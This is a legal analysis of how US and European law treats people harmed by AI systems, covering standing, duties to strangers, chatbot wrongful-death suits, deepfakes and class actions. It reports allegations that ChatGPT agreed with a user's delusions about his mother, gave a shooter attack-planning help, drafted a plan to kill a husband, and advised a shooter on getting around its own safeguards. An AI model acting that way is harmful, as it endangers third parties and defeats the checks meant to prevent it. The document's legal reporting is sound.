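- In July 2026 a California court dismissed claims that Google had switched on its Gemini AI features in Gmail and other products by default. As Inside Class Actions, a law firm blog, reports, the plaintiffs had described what Gemini could do with their data but not what it had done. They were Google's own users, and an outsider would usually know even less.
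- In New York, a judge found no concrete injury when an AI-powered marketing platform allegedly collected and sold people's email addresses and browser details. The plaintiffs planned to ask for reconsideration, according to Mealey's' *Web Users Ask Judge To Reconsider Dismissal Of Class Action Suit* (2026).
- In 2023 a law firm lost a suit against DoNotPay, which advertised an AI "robot lawyer". The firm had sued for all US law firms but had not alleged any concrete injury, according to LawNext's *In Case of Real Lawyers Against a Robot Lawyer, Federal Court Dismisses* (2023).

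The rulings on data collection continue a trend that began before these products existed. Inside Class Actions' *Another Court Dismisses Website Privacy Suit for Lack of Article III Standing* (2026) describes a growing number of similar dismissals in cases about ordinary website tracking. None of these suits involved a person who had lost a flat or a job, so they are a poor guide to how a rejected applicant would fare in court.

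The outcome can also depend on which older harm the judge compares the claim to. In November 2024 a New York federal judge dismissed a suit by the news site Raw Story, which accused OpenAI of removing copyright details from its articles before training ChatGPT on them. She saw no concrete harm, partly because ChatGPT was unlikely to reproduce any particular article. In 2025 another judge of the same court let the news site The Intercept sue over much the same conduct because he thought the harm was close enough to that of copyright infringement.

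### Missing a consultation or a notice

People denied a consultation that the law required can sue with less proof. *Lujan* gives the example of someone who lives next to the site of a planned dam. If the agency fails to write an environmental impact statement, she can sue even if the dam will take years to build and she cannot show that the statement would have changed the decision. The Court relaxes the requirements of redress and imminence for her, but not for a person at the other end of the country, because the missing procedure protects her home. The local citizens' council in the Sandy Butte ski resort case easily met this test because its members lived in the area.

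Suppose a law requires a city to consult benefit claimants before it buys fraud software, and the city skips the consultation. In federal court, a current claimant would need to show only that the software is likely to score her and could cost her money. She would not have to prove that the city would have refused the software if it had consulted claimants. A campaigner in another state would have no standing. Someone who might claim benefits one day would probably not have it either, because her harm, like that of the woman who might go back to Sri Lanka, is not imminent.

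A missing notice from a private company is harder to sue over. Two of the claims in *TransUnion* were that the company had sent people their credit files and the terrorist alerts in separate envelopes, and had left a summary of their rights out of the second one. The Supreme Court let only Ramirez pursue these claims, because there was no evidence that anyone else had even opened the letters. A rejected tenant who received no notice should therefore show what she would have done with one. For instance, she might show that the landlord's report contained another woman's eviction, and that she could have had it corrected before he let the flat to someone else.

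The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026) may make it easier to sue over an unfair procedure. A congressman challenged an Illinois rule that let officials count postal ballots arriving up to two weeks after election day. He had won his previous election with 75% of the vote, so he could not easily claim that the rule would make him lose. The Court held that he had standing to sue because a candidate has a personal interest in a lawful count, whether he wins or loses. It compared him to a runner in a 100-metre race that the organisers extend to 105 metres.

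A job applicant could try the same argument about an unlawful hiring tool, since she was also competing and might never find out whether she would have won under fair rules. But lower courts could easily reject it, because the Court in *Bost* stressed that candidates "are not common competitors in the economic marketplace" and confined its ruling to the counting of votes. Justice Barrett, joined by Justice Kagan, objected to a "bespoke" rule for candidates and would have relied on the money the congressman spent on monitoring the count. Justice Jackson argued in dissent that every voter has the same interest in a fair election.

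### Suits by organisations

An organisation can sue in a federal court for its members or for itself. To sue for its members, it has to show that at least one of them would have standing, that the case is related to its purpose, and that the members do not each need to take part. A tenants' union could do this if the software had rejected one of its members. But the union has to find such a member, and she may not want her landlord to know.

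An organisation that sues on its own behalf must show an injury of its own. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a property company gave false information about vacant flats to Black employees of a housing organisation. The organisation had standing because it ran an advice service for people looking for homes, and the false information directly interfered with that work. Many organisations later argued that they had standing whenever they spent time and money opposing something.

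In *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, medical associations had paid for studies of mifepristone and campaigned against the government's decisions on the drug. The Supreme Court held that these efforts did not entitle them to sue, because an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". Otherwise, the Court reasoned, any group could challenge almost any policy by spending a dollar opposing it. The Court called *Havens* an unusual case, and Justice Thomas wrote separately to question whether organisations should be able to sue for their members at all.

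A digital rights group that studies tenant screening therefore could not sue just because it spent money on that research. A housing advice service might still have standing if a screening company gave its advisers false reports about their clients.

### Is the rule too strict?

The associations also argued that if they could not sue, perhaps nobody could. The Court replied that some questions belong to elected politicians. That answer can leave serious harm without a remedy when the harm is spread thinly over many people.

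Suppose a voice-cloning tool raises the yearly chance of falling for telephone fraud from 1% to 1.1% in a city of a million people, adding 1,000 victims a year. Before the fraud happens, no resident can show that she is likely to be one of them. Afterwards there are 11,000 victims, and each has about a 9% chance of being one of the extra 1,000. A victim will struggle to show that the tool caused her loss unless a recording or the company's logs connect it to her call.

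Some critics object mainly to judges overruling Congress. Justice Thomas and three liberal colleagues argued in *TransUnion* that the company had broken duties it owed to each of the 8,185 people, and that this was enough for them to sue. Justice Kagan wrote that the ruling turned standing into "a tool of judicial aggrandizement", according to the law firm Jackson & Campbell's *SCOTUS Opinion*. She also said the Court had never before barred people from suing when Congress had specifically allowed them to, Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion* reports. Justice Jackson, dissenting in *Diamond*, where the fuel producers won, complained that the Court seems to let businesses sue more readily than ordinary people.

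The main defence of the rule is the separation of powers. In *TransUnion* the majority imagined a law giving every American $100 from any business that broke any pollution law anywhere. A woman in Hawaii could then collect money for pollution in Maine that had never touched her. The majority argued that it is for the executive branch, which answers to voters, to decide when to enforce the law for the public, not for private plaintiffs and their lawyers. A court raised a related worry in 2024 when it ruled against people suing OpenAI and called their complaints "policy grievances that are not suitable for resolution by federal courts" (quoted by Stortz, Callen and Love in *Litigation Minute*).

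Standing also protects the people most affected, because it lets them decide whether to sue. A woman shown in a sexualised image might not want a campaign group to make her the subject of a famous case.

These are good reasons for turning away the woman in Hawaii but weaker ones for turning away the 6,332 people, because the false records were about those people and Congress had ordered the company to take care over each person's file. The advice to try politics instead also assumes that people know they have been affected, and someone with a secret label doesn't know.

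### State courts and Europe

Article III does not apply to US state courts, and many of them require less from people who want to sue. An amusement park took a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass, and his mother sued, saying the park had not obtained the written consent that Illinois's biometric privacy law required. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that she could sue without showing any further harm. In 2021 North Carolina's highest court ruled that the state's constitution does not require an injury in fact when a statute gives someone the right to sue.

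Other states are stricter. In March 2026 a New York trial court dismissed a woman's claim over an inaccurate credit record because she had not alleged actual harm, according to Orrick's *New York court rules procedural FCRA violation without alleged damages insufficient...* (2026). She had gone to state court because she accepted that she had no standing in federal court, so the dismissal left her with no court in which to enforce her right under federal law.

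In Europe, data protection law covers more kinds of harm. Austria's postal service used an algorithm that guessed people's political views and linked one man to a far-right party. The postal service did not share the guess with anyone, but the man was upset and claimed €1,000. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach of the law does not by itself entitle someone to compensation, but that the harm does not have to reach any level of seriousness. Distress over a guess that was never shared can therefore count if the person proves it. Later that year, the court ruled in a Bulgarian hacking case that fear of future misuse of one's data can also count as damage.

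Several European countries also let associations sue even if they have not been harmed themselves. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that a German consumer federation could sue Facebook's parent company under data protection law without instructions from any particular user. In the Netherlands, civil liberties groups and a trade union helped bring a case against SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to find people at risk of committing benefit fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. To bring a similar case, US groups would first have had to find a member whom the system had harmed or was about to harm.

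In a 2024 climate case against Switzerland, the European Court of Human Rights let an association of more than 2,000 older women proceed but turned away four individual members, because the four had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough. The court reasoned that when so many people share a harm, an association can be the only practical way to bring it before a judge. It required the association to be lawfully established, to exist to defend people against that harm and to represent the people affected.

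People who want to challenge an EU law directly in the EU's own courts usually have to show that the law affects them differently from everyone else. Someone who challenged the AI Act for being too weak would almost certainly fail.

### Writing a law that survives review

A legislature cannot remove the injury requirement from federal courts, but it can make the requirement easier to meet, first by naming the harm. In *Lujan*, Justice Kennedy wrote that Congress must at least "identify the injury it seeks to vindicate" and connect it to the people who may sue. A law that lets "any person" sue over "any violation" does neither. A better clause would state that a screening company harms an applicant when it gives a landlord a false record about her, and would let her sue for it.

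The harm should also resemble one that courts already recognise, such as defamation, disclosure of private information or financial loss. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which took effect in 2024, lets people sue over tools whose main purpose is to copy their image or voice without permission. Stortz and colleagues think this probably limits the Act to suits by specific individuals. This limit makes the Act less useful against harm to large groups, but it leaves little doubt about who has been injured. For automated decisions, a law could state that sending a false label to software that acts on it counts as publishing the label. Judges would not have to accept this, but the 150 applicants whose labels nobody read would have a stronger argument.

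A right to notice works best when it belongs to particular people. If the law requires a landlord to tell applicants, before he decides, that software is scoring them, each applicant has something to lose. A company's general duty to inform the public gives no particular person such a stake. The law should also state the purpose of the notice, such as letting applicants correct an error or ask for a human review, so that an applicant who never received it can point to the chance she missed.

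A state legislature can also let people sue in state court without proving any further harm, if the state's constitution allows this. A company may be able to move such a case to federal court, but the judge there must send it back if the plaintiff lacks federal standing.

Even under a well-drafted law, the 8,000 people whose labels never left the vendor will probably not get damages in federal court. A regulator can act without having been injured, so the law should let it inspect the vendor's files and order corrections before the labels go out.

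## What an AI company owes to strangers

Even with standing, someone harmed by another person's use of a chatbot needs a cause of action against the chatbot's maker. Most such suits rely on tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm certain people. A company clearly owes this duty to its customers. Courts took a long time to extend it to strangers, and its reach is still disputed when the product is a chatbot.

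### How product law came to cover bystanders

Under the old rule, a person hurt by a defective or poorly maintained product could usually sue only if she had a contract with the company responsible. In the English case *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), a mail coach broke down and crippled its driver. He lost his suit because the defendant's contract to keep the coach in repair was with the Postmaster General. Lord Abinger, one of the judges, worried that a ruling for the driver would let every injured passenger, and even an injured passerby, sue.

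New York's highest court stopped applying this rule to carelessly made products in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916). Buick sold a car to a dealer, who sold it to Donald MacPherson. The wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and the car threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, but a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect. Judge Cardozo held that a manufacturer must take care if its product will be dangerous when badly made and the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without further tests. The duty came from the foreseeable danger, so MacPherson did not need a contract with Buick.

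*MacPherson* protected people who used a product, but whether it also protected pedestrians was less clear. In 1963 the California Supreme Court made manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they had been careful, a rule known as strict liability. The court extended the rule to bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969). Sandra Elmore's nearly new car went out of control, apparently because part of the drive shaft had come loose, and hit an oncoming car. The court allowed claims from both Elmore and the people in the other car. It reasoned that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, because they can't inspect the car or choose a reputable make as a buyer can.

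That reasoning suits people harmed by a chatbot they never used, but product liability mainly covers bodily injury and damage to property. A rejected rental applicant has suffered neither, so she would normally have to rely on another law, such as one against discrimination.

A court also has to be willing to treat a chatbot as a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes courts that look at a particular feature, such as a warning or a safeguard, and ask whether it works like part of an ordinary product. These courts avoid the general question of whether software is a product.

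In California, a claimant can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, she can show that the design caused her injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes how the parents of Adam Raine, a teenage ChatGPT user who killed himself, rely on consumer expectations. Weighing benefits against risks is probably better for a bystander, because she may have no expectations of a chatbot she has never used, while harm to her plainly counts as a risk.

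### Protecting a stranger from someone else's violence

Elmore's car caused the crash by itself, but a chatbot user who kills someone has decided to do it. US law does not normally require anyone to stop another person from committing a crime. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976).

Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a university hospital in Berkeley that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

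The California Supreme Court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient can create a duty to the people the patient threatens. A therapist who knows that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone, or who should know it by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect that person, for example by warning them or calling the police. The campus police had no such relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff, so her parents' claim against them failed. In dissent, Justice Clark argued that patients would confide less in their therapists and that therapists cannot predict violence reliably.

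California later limited this duty. One county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood, and he then killed one. In 1980 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood, because he had not threatened any particular child. A 1985 statute restricted psychotherapists' liability to cases where a patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

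A company can be liable to a stranger, even without a special relationship, if its own conduct created the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered money to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to find the disc jockey forced another driver off the road and killed him. The driver had nothing to do with the contest, but the California Supreme Court held the station liable because reckless driving was a foreseeable result of its broadcasts.

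People suing a chatbot's maker can therefore argue that the chatbot made its user more dangerous, as in *Weirum*, or that the company knew the user was dangerous and did nothing, as in *Tarasoff*. The first argument is about the chatbot's design, and the second is about how the company's staff responded to what they saw.

### The estate of Suzanne Adams

Suzanne Adams was 83 and lived with her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, in Greenwich, Connecticut. Police said he killed her and then himself in August 2025. According to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, First County Bank sued OpenAI that December as her executor, in a California state court in San Francisco. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that the suit was the first to connect a chatbot to a homicide.

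The estate mainly argues that OpenAI designed a defective product. It alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg his mother was watching him and agreed that she had tried to poison him. It also alleges that OpenAI made the model too agreeable and squeezed months of safety testing into a week. The defendants include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its partner Microsoft. The estate wants damages and an order requiring OpenAI to install safeguards.

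The complaint makes much the same point as *Elmore*, describing Adams as someone who never used ChatGPT and "had no ability to protect herself from a danger she could not see". In its first statement, OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and described its work on safeguards, but did not address the allegations.

When the estate sued, it did not have Soelberg's full chat history, which it said OpenAI had refused to hand over. Soelberg had posted hours of video of his chats online, but Collins and colleagues note that the public chats contained no specific conversation about killing his mother or himself. Without the full history, the estate would have to persuade a jury that agreeing with a man's delusions about his mother made violence against her foreseeable.

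In February 2026 a judge grouped the Adams estate's case with 11 others and paused them all until another judge was assigned. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026) records that OpenAI supported the grouping and the estate opposed it. Each family keeps its own claim, but one judge manages all the cases, which saves money and avoids conflicting rulings. However, the lawyers who asked for the grouping described their cases as ones about "consumers injured or killed through use" of ChatGPT, and Adams was not a consumer. The question of what OpenAI owed someone who never used its product could become a side issue.

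KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (autumn 2026) describes families who have taken OpenAI to court in San Francisco and do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible.

Soelberg's estate has brought a separate suit in federal court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that on 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg rejected OpenAI's argument that the state case made the federal one unnecessary. He found that the two cases did not overlap enough to justify stopping the federal one, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling allowed a user's estate to continue its suit but did not decide whether OpenAI owed Suzanne Adams a duty.

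### Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI's safety system had flagged her ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. The company closed the account in June 2025 without telling the police, and she opened another one.

The families say two OpenAI employees had reviewed the first account, considered its user a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI says it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for notifying police (McIntyre, 2026). Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police.

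In April 2026, the first families sued OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Thirty survivors and witnesses followed in September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI walking away from mediation, which he called inexcusable, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province then sued, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, and so did the local school district.

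*OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) counted the suits against OpenAI in early September. Most came from this one shooting, so the number of suits is a poor guide to how often chatbots contribute to violence.

*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss in September. In November, OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to throw out all 41 suits. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that most of the shooter's chat logs must become public, but did not settle whether OpenAI is liable.

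The Florida State University suits concern a shooting on 17 April 2025. In May 2026 the widow of one of the victims sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in federal court in Tallahassee. News4JAX's *Family sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped Florida State shooter plan attack* (2026) lists negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment among her claims against OpenAI. Negligent entrustment means giving something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk driver. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) for an anonymous plaintiff in San Francisco also accuses OpenAI of negligent entrustment. Cross's *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (2026) reports that Reese Gourley, a survivor of the Florida shooting, filed a separate suit in August.

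OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Ikner facts anyone could find in public sources and did not encourage him, as Engadget's *OpenAI sued by spouse of FSU shooting victim* reports. In its motion to dismiss one of the suits, it argued that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. By October the widow had filed her reply.

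### How good are the defences?

OpenAI's most intuitive defence is that the killer, not the chatbot, caused the deaths. In tort law, someone else's deliberate crime often relieves a defendant of liability, but normally not if the crime was foreseeable, especially if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

This defence is stronger in some cases than in others. Giving someone facts they could find in a library probably makes little difference to whether an attack happens, so OpenAI's answer in Florida has some force if the logs support it. But the widow alleges that ChatGPT did more than this, including telling Ikner how many victims would attract national attention. The defence is weaker still when a chatbot adapts its help to one person's crime. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT wrote a woman in North Carolina a "personalized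 plan" to kill her husband.

The Tumbler Ridge families have the best evidence that the harm was foreseeable, because OpenAI's own system had flagged the shooter. But the attack came about eight months after OpenAI closed her first account. If the families argue that OpenAI should have called the police, they will also have to show that a call would probably have prevented the shooting. What OpenAI knew about her second account could matter more, since that account was closer to the attack.

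The duty-to-warn argument is more difficult. Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, relies on the *Tarasoff* rule, arguing that ChatGPT played a therapist's role for some users, including the shooter. According to McIntyre, OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is true, and the 1985 statute covers only psychotherapists. However, *Tarasoff* rested on a general principle about special relationships, and the same court could recognise a new kind of relationship. OpenAI can also rely on the 1980 ruling about the threatened neighbourhood, unless the logs identify the people the shooter meant to attack.

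There is also a practical objection to a broad duty, which is that most reports could be false alarms. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and 100 of them are planning an attack. A detector that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the others would still produce about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its reports to the police would be right. Many innocent people would get a visit from the police over a novel or a dark joke, and people in distress might stop confiding in chatbots.

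Human review would make the reports much more accurate. If reviewers dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 80 of the 90 real cases, 44% of the reports would be right. A duty to act on threats that a company's own reviewers find credible would therefore be much easier to justify than a duty to report every flag. It would also fit the Tumbler Ridge families' allegations. Its main weakness is that a company could avoid it by employing fewer reviewers, so a law would also have to require reasonable review.

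In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment should protect conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. Some earlier rulings help the company. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. In 2002 another ruled against parents who blamed video games for a school shooting in Kentucky.

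But the radio station in *Weirum* made a free speech argument too, and lost. A chatbot also differs from a book because it responds to what one person has told it, and its maker can see the conversation. The Florida widow argues that free speech does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to treat another company's chatbot output as protected speech, though the family was suing over the death of a user.

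Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided, so a victim usually cannot sue a social network over another member's post. The law does not protect a company that helped create the information. The Florida complaint argues that OpenAI cannot use this protection because it trained the model and runs it as an active product. That seems right for sentences the model writes itself. OpenAI would have a better case if its chatbot had only quoted a web page.

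Companies can also argue that a case is in the wrong court. OpenAI argued that the Tumbler Ridge suits belonged in British Columbia, where the shooting happened. The families answered that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California, and that under British Columbia's wrongful death rules some of them could recover little more than funeral costs. US judges usually give less weight to a foreigner's choice of court, and less generous law abroad is not normally enough to keep a case in the United States. The location of the staff is therefore probably the families' better argument.

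In an unrelated case, OpenAI had resisted being sued in Canada. *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that Ontario's appeal court dismissed OpenAI's appeal and let the suit proceed in that province. Different claims can belong in different places, but arguing over where to sue takes time and money before anyone considers the harm, and a large news publisher can afford that more easily than a bereaved family.

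### Generated images and false statements

People shown in AI-generated sexual images have sued too. One proposed class action is against xAI and Stability AI, which makes image-generating models. In September 2026, a federal judge in California refused to pause a proposed class action that women brought over images made with Grok, or to move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The judge did not decide whether the women should win.

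The defence that a user caused the harm is weaker here, because xAI's own system makes the image. The user writes the request, but the company decides which requests the system will refuse. Section 230 is also a poor fit for an image that the system itself created.

Someone who sues an AI company can benefit from never having accepted its terms. In January 2026 xAI responded to one woman's suit over Grok images by suing her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring her claims there. A woman who has never had an account can reply that she never agreed to those terms.

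False statements about people have produced more finished cases than violence has:

| Who complained | What the AI system said | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Walters, a US radio host | ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters faced a claim of embezzlement | A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 |
| Jeffery Battle, a US aerospace educator | Microsoft's Bing confused him with a convicted terrorist | A judge sent the case to private arbitration in October 2024 |
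| Robby Starbuck, a US activist | Meta's chatbot linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol | Meta settled in August 2025 |
| Campact, a German campaign group | Grok said it received taxpayers' money | A Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop repeating this in September 2025 |

Walters lost for several reasons. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, which gave him a reason to doubt the answer, and he soon worked out that the story was false. Walters had lost no money, and the judge found that OpenAI had not been careless. Such warnings would do less to protect someone whose employer or landlord ignored them.

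A business that loses customers is in a stronger position. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI summary that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the solar company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts because of the summary.

Battle's case went to arbitration because of Microsoft's terms of use, so he might have had a public hearing if he had never been a customer. Starbuck's case ended in a private agreement, which sets no rule for anyone else.

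A US claimant also has to show that the company was at fault. Someone the law treats as a public figure must show that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. An early complaint is therefore useful. A company can say it didn't know its chatbot would invent a particular crime, but that excuse is much weaker if the victim has reported the error and the chatbot keeps repeating it.

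### Europe's new product law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets any individual injured by a defective product claim compensation, whether or not they bought or used it. The 1985 law it replaces also protected bystanders, but left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

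The new directive also makes it easier to prove a case. If a claimant shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the claimant shows that this is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can then try to disprove what the court has presumed.

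The defence that the user's own act caused the harm is weaker under this directive. When a defect and another person's act together cause an injury, that act does not reduce the company's liability to the victim. A family like the Adamses would still need to show that the chatbot was defective and that the defect contributed to the death.

A chatbot maker would probably reply that the directive does not treat information as a product. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in 2021, in a case brought by a reader of an Austrian newspaper. She had hurt her skin by following an article that said to leave grated horseradish on it for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A claimant against a chatbot's maker should therefore focus more on how the software behaves, such as whether it keeps agreeing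 with a user who shows signs of psychosis, than on any single false sentence.

The directive covers death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. A woman who develops a diagnosed illness after someone circulates a generated image of her might qualify. The directive does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses, so a rejected rental applicant would not qualify.

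A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped her. Proposed by the European Commission in 2022, it would have made it easier to prove in national claims that someone's fault had caused harm through an AI system. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault had led to the harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A rejected applicant in Europe can still use discrimination and data protection law, but she must prove her case largely under each country's ordinary rules.

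### What these suits make public

A lawsuit can force a company to produce records that nobody outside it has seen. Chambers notes that a company may have to disclose its design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments before trial, even if it eventually wins. For someone who never used the product, such disclosure may be the only way to learn what happened.

OpenAI wanted to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs sealed, citing Canadian privacy law and the police investigation. Judge Corley found that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed keeping the logs secret. She ordered the release of the logs on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The magazine Mother Jones had already made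 some of the chats public and reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on getting around its safeguards.

Regulators can also demand documents, and they don't need a victim who can pay a lawyer. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce records about the shooting, but OpenAI challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The commissioner also might not publish everything it receives, whereas US court records are open by default. But a settlement can end a lawsuit before most of the records come out. If the mediation with the Tumbler Ridge families had succeeded, there might have been no ruling on the logs.

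A company that is sued must also state its position. OpenAI has told a court that it had no duty to warn the police about the shooter. Legislators who disagree can write such a duty into law without waiting for the judge to rule.

Fear of liability may lead companies to consider strangers before releasing a product, much as car makers came to consider pedestrians. But a court hears from strangers only after somebody has been hurt. The people of Tumbler Ridge had no say in the threshold OpenAI applied in June 2025 for calling the police. If they win damages, OpenAI will have a strong reason to change that threshold, but it could choose the new one without consulting them.

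## Suing as a group

A family whose relative was killed may have a claim large enough to pay for years of litigation, but most people affected by AI lose much less. The American judge Richard Posner wrote of small claims in 2004 that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". Suppose screening software wrongly rejects a rental applicant, who then spends $600 on new application fees and a few weeks in a motel. To prove that the software treats people like her unfairly, she would need a lawyer and a statistician, who could easily cost $60,000.

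Now suppose the software did the same to 3,000 applicants, who lost $1.8 million between them. A suit for all of them might cost $450,000, because the lawyers would have to gather more evidence and contact more people, but that is only $150 each. A law firm might take the case for a share of the winnings, so the applicants would pay nothing in advance. The company could have settled with one applicant for a few thousand dollars, but it has to take a claim for $1.8 million seriously.

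In the United States, people sue as a group mainly through class actions, in which a few named people sue for everyone in the same position. The other members don't have to hire a lawyer or go to court.

### How a US class action works

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs class actions in federal court. A case for money usually goes like this:

1. The named plaintiffs sue for themselves and for a proposed class, such as everyone rejected because of a certain score.
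2. The company asks the judge to dismiss the case. If the judge refuses, the two sides exchange evidence.
3. The plaintiffs ask the judge to certify the class, which means allowing them to sue for everyone in it.
4. The members receive a notice and can opt out. The result binds everyone who stays in.
5. The case goes to trial or, much more often, the two sides settle. The judge holds a hearing, at which members can object, and approves the settlement only if it is "fair, reasonable, and adequate".

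A court can certify a class only if it passes four tests. The class must have too many members to sue separately, and they must share at least one question of law or fact. The named plaintiffs' claims must be typical of the class, and they and their lawyers must be able to protect everyone else's interests.

If the class wants money, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones, and a class action must be better than the alternatives. These extra tests do not apply when the class only wants a court order about conduct that affects all its members. An order is therefore easier to seek than money, which suits people who mainly want the software changed.

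### Whether one algorithm raises one question

The leading case on shared questions is *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011). A few women sued Wal-Mart on behalf of about 1.5 million female employees, arguing that local managers favoured men in pay and promotion. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the women did not share a common question, because thousands of managers had made millions of separate decisions for their own reasons. A common question had to be one a court could answer for everyone "in one stroke".

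The Court said that a biased test given to all of an employer's applicants, for example, would have been enough. Wal-Mart had no such test, but screening software is very much like one. If a program gives lower scores to older applicants than to equally qualified younger ones, a single statistical study could show this for the whole class. People scored by an algorithm may therefore find it easier to sue together than people judged by many different managers.

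The same software can still affect applicants very differently. Suppose 200 landlords buy the same score. One automatically rejects everyone below 600, another looks at the score after meeting the applicant, and a third never opens the report. Whether the software gives Black applicants lower scores is a question common to the whole class, but whether it cost a particular applicant a flat depends on how that landlord used the score. After *TransUnion*, federal courts also cannot award damages to class members whom the software did not harm.

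Lawyers can reduce this problem by defining the class narrowly, such as people rejected by landlords who applied a cutoff automatically. A narrow class is easier to certify but leaves out people whose landlords gave the score only some weight. Legislators could help by requiring vendors and landlords to record which version of the software scored each applicant, what the cutoff was and whether anyone overrode the result.

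### Louis v. SafeRent

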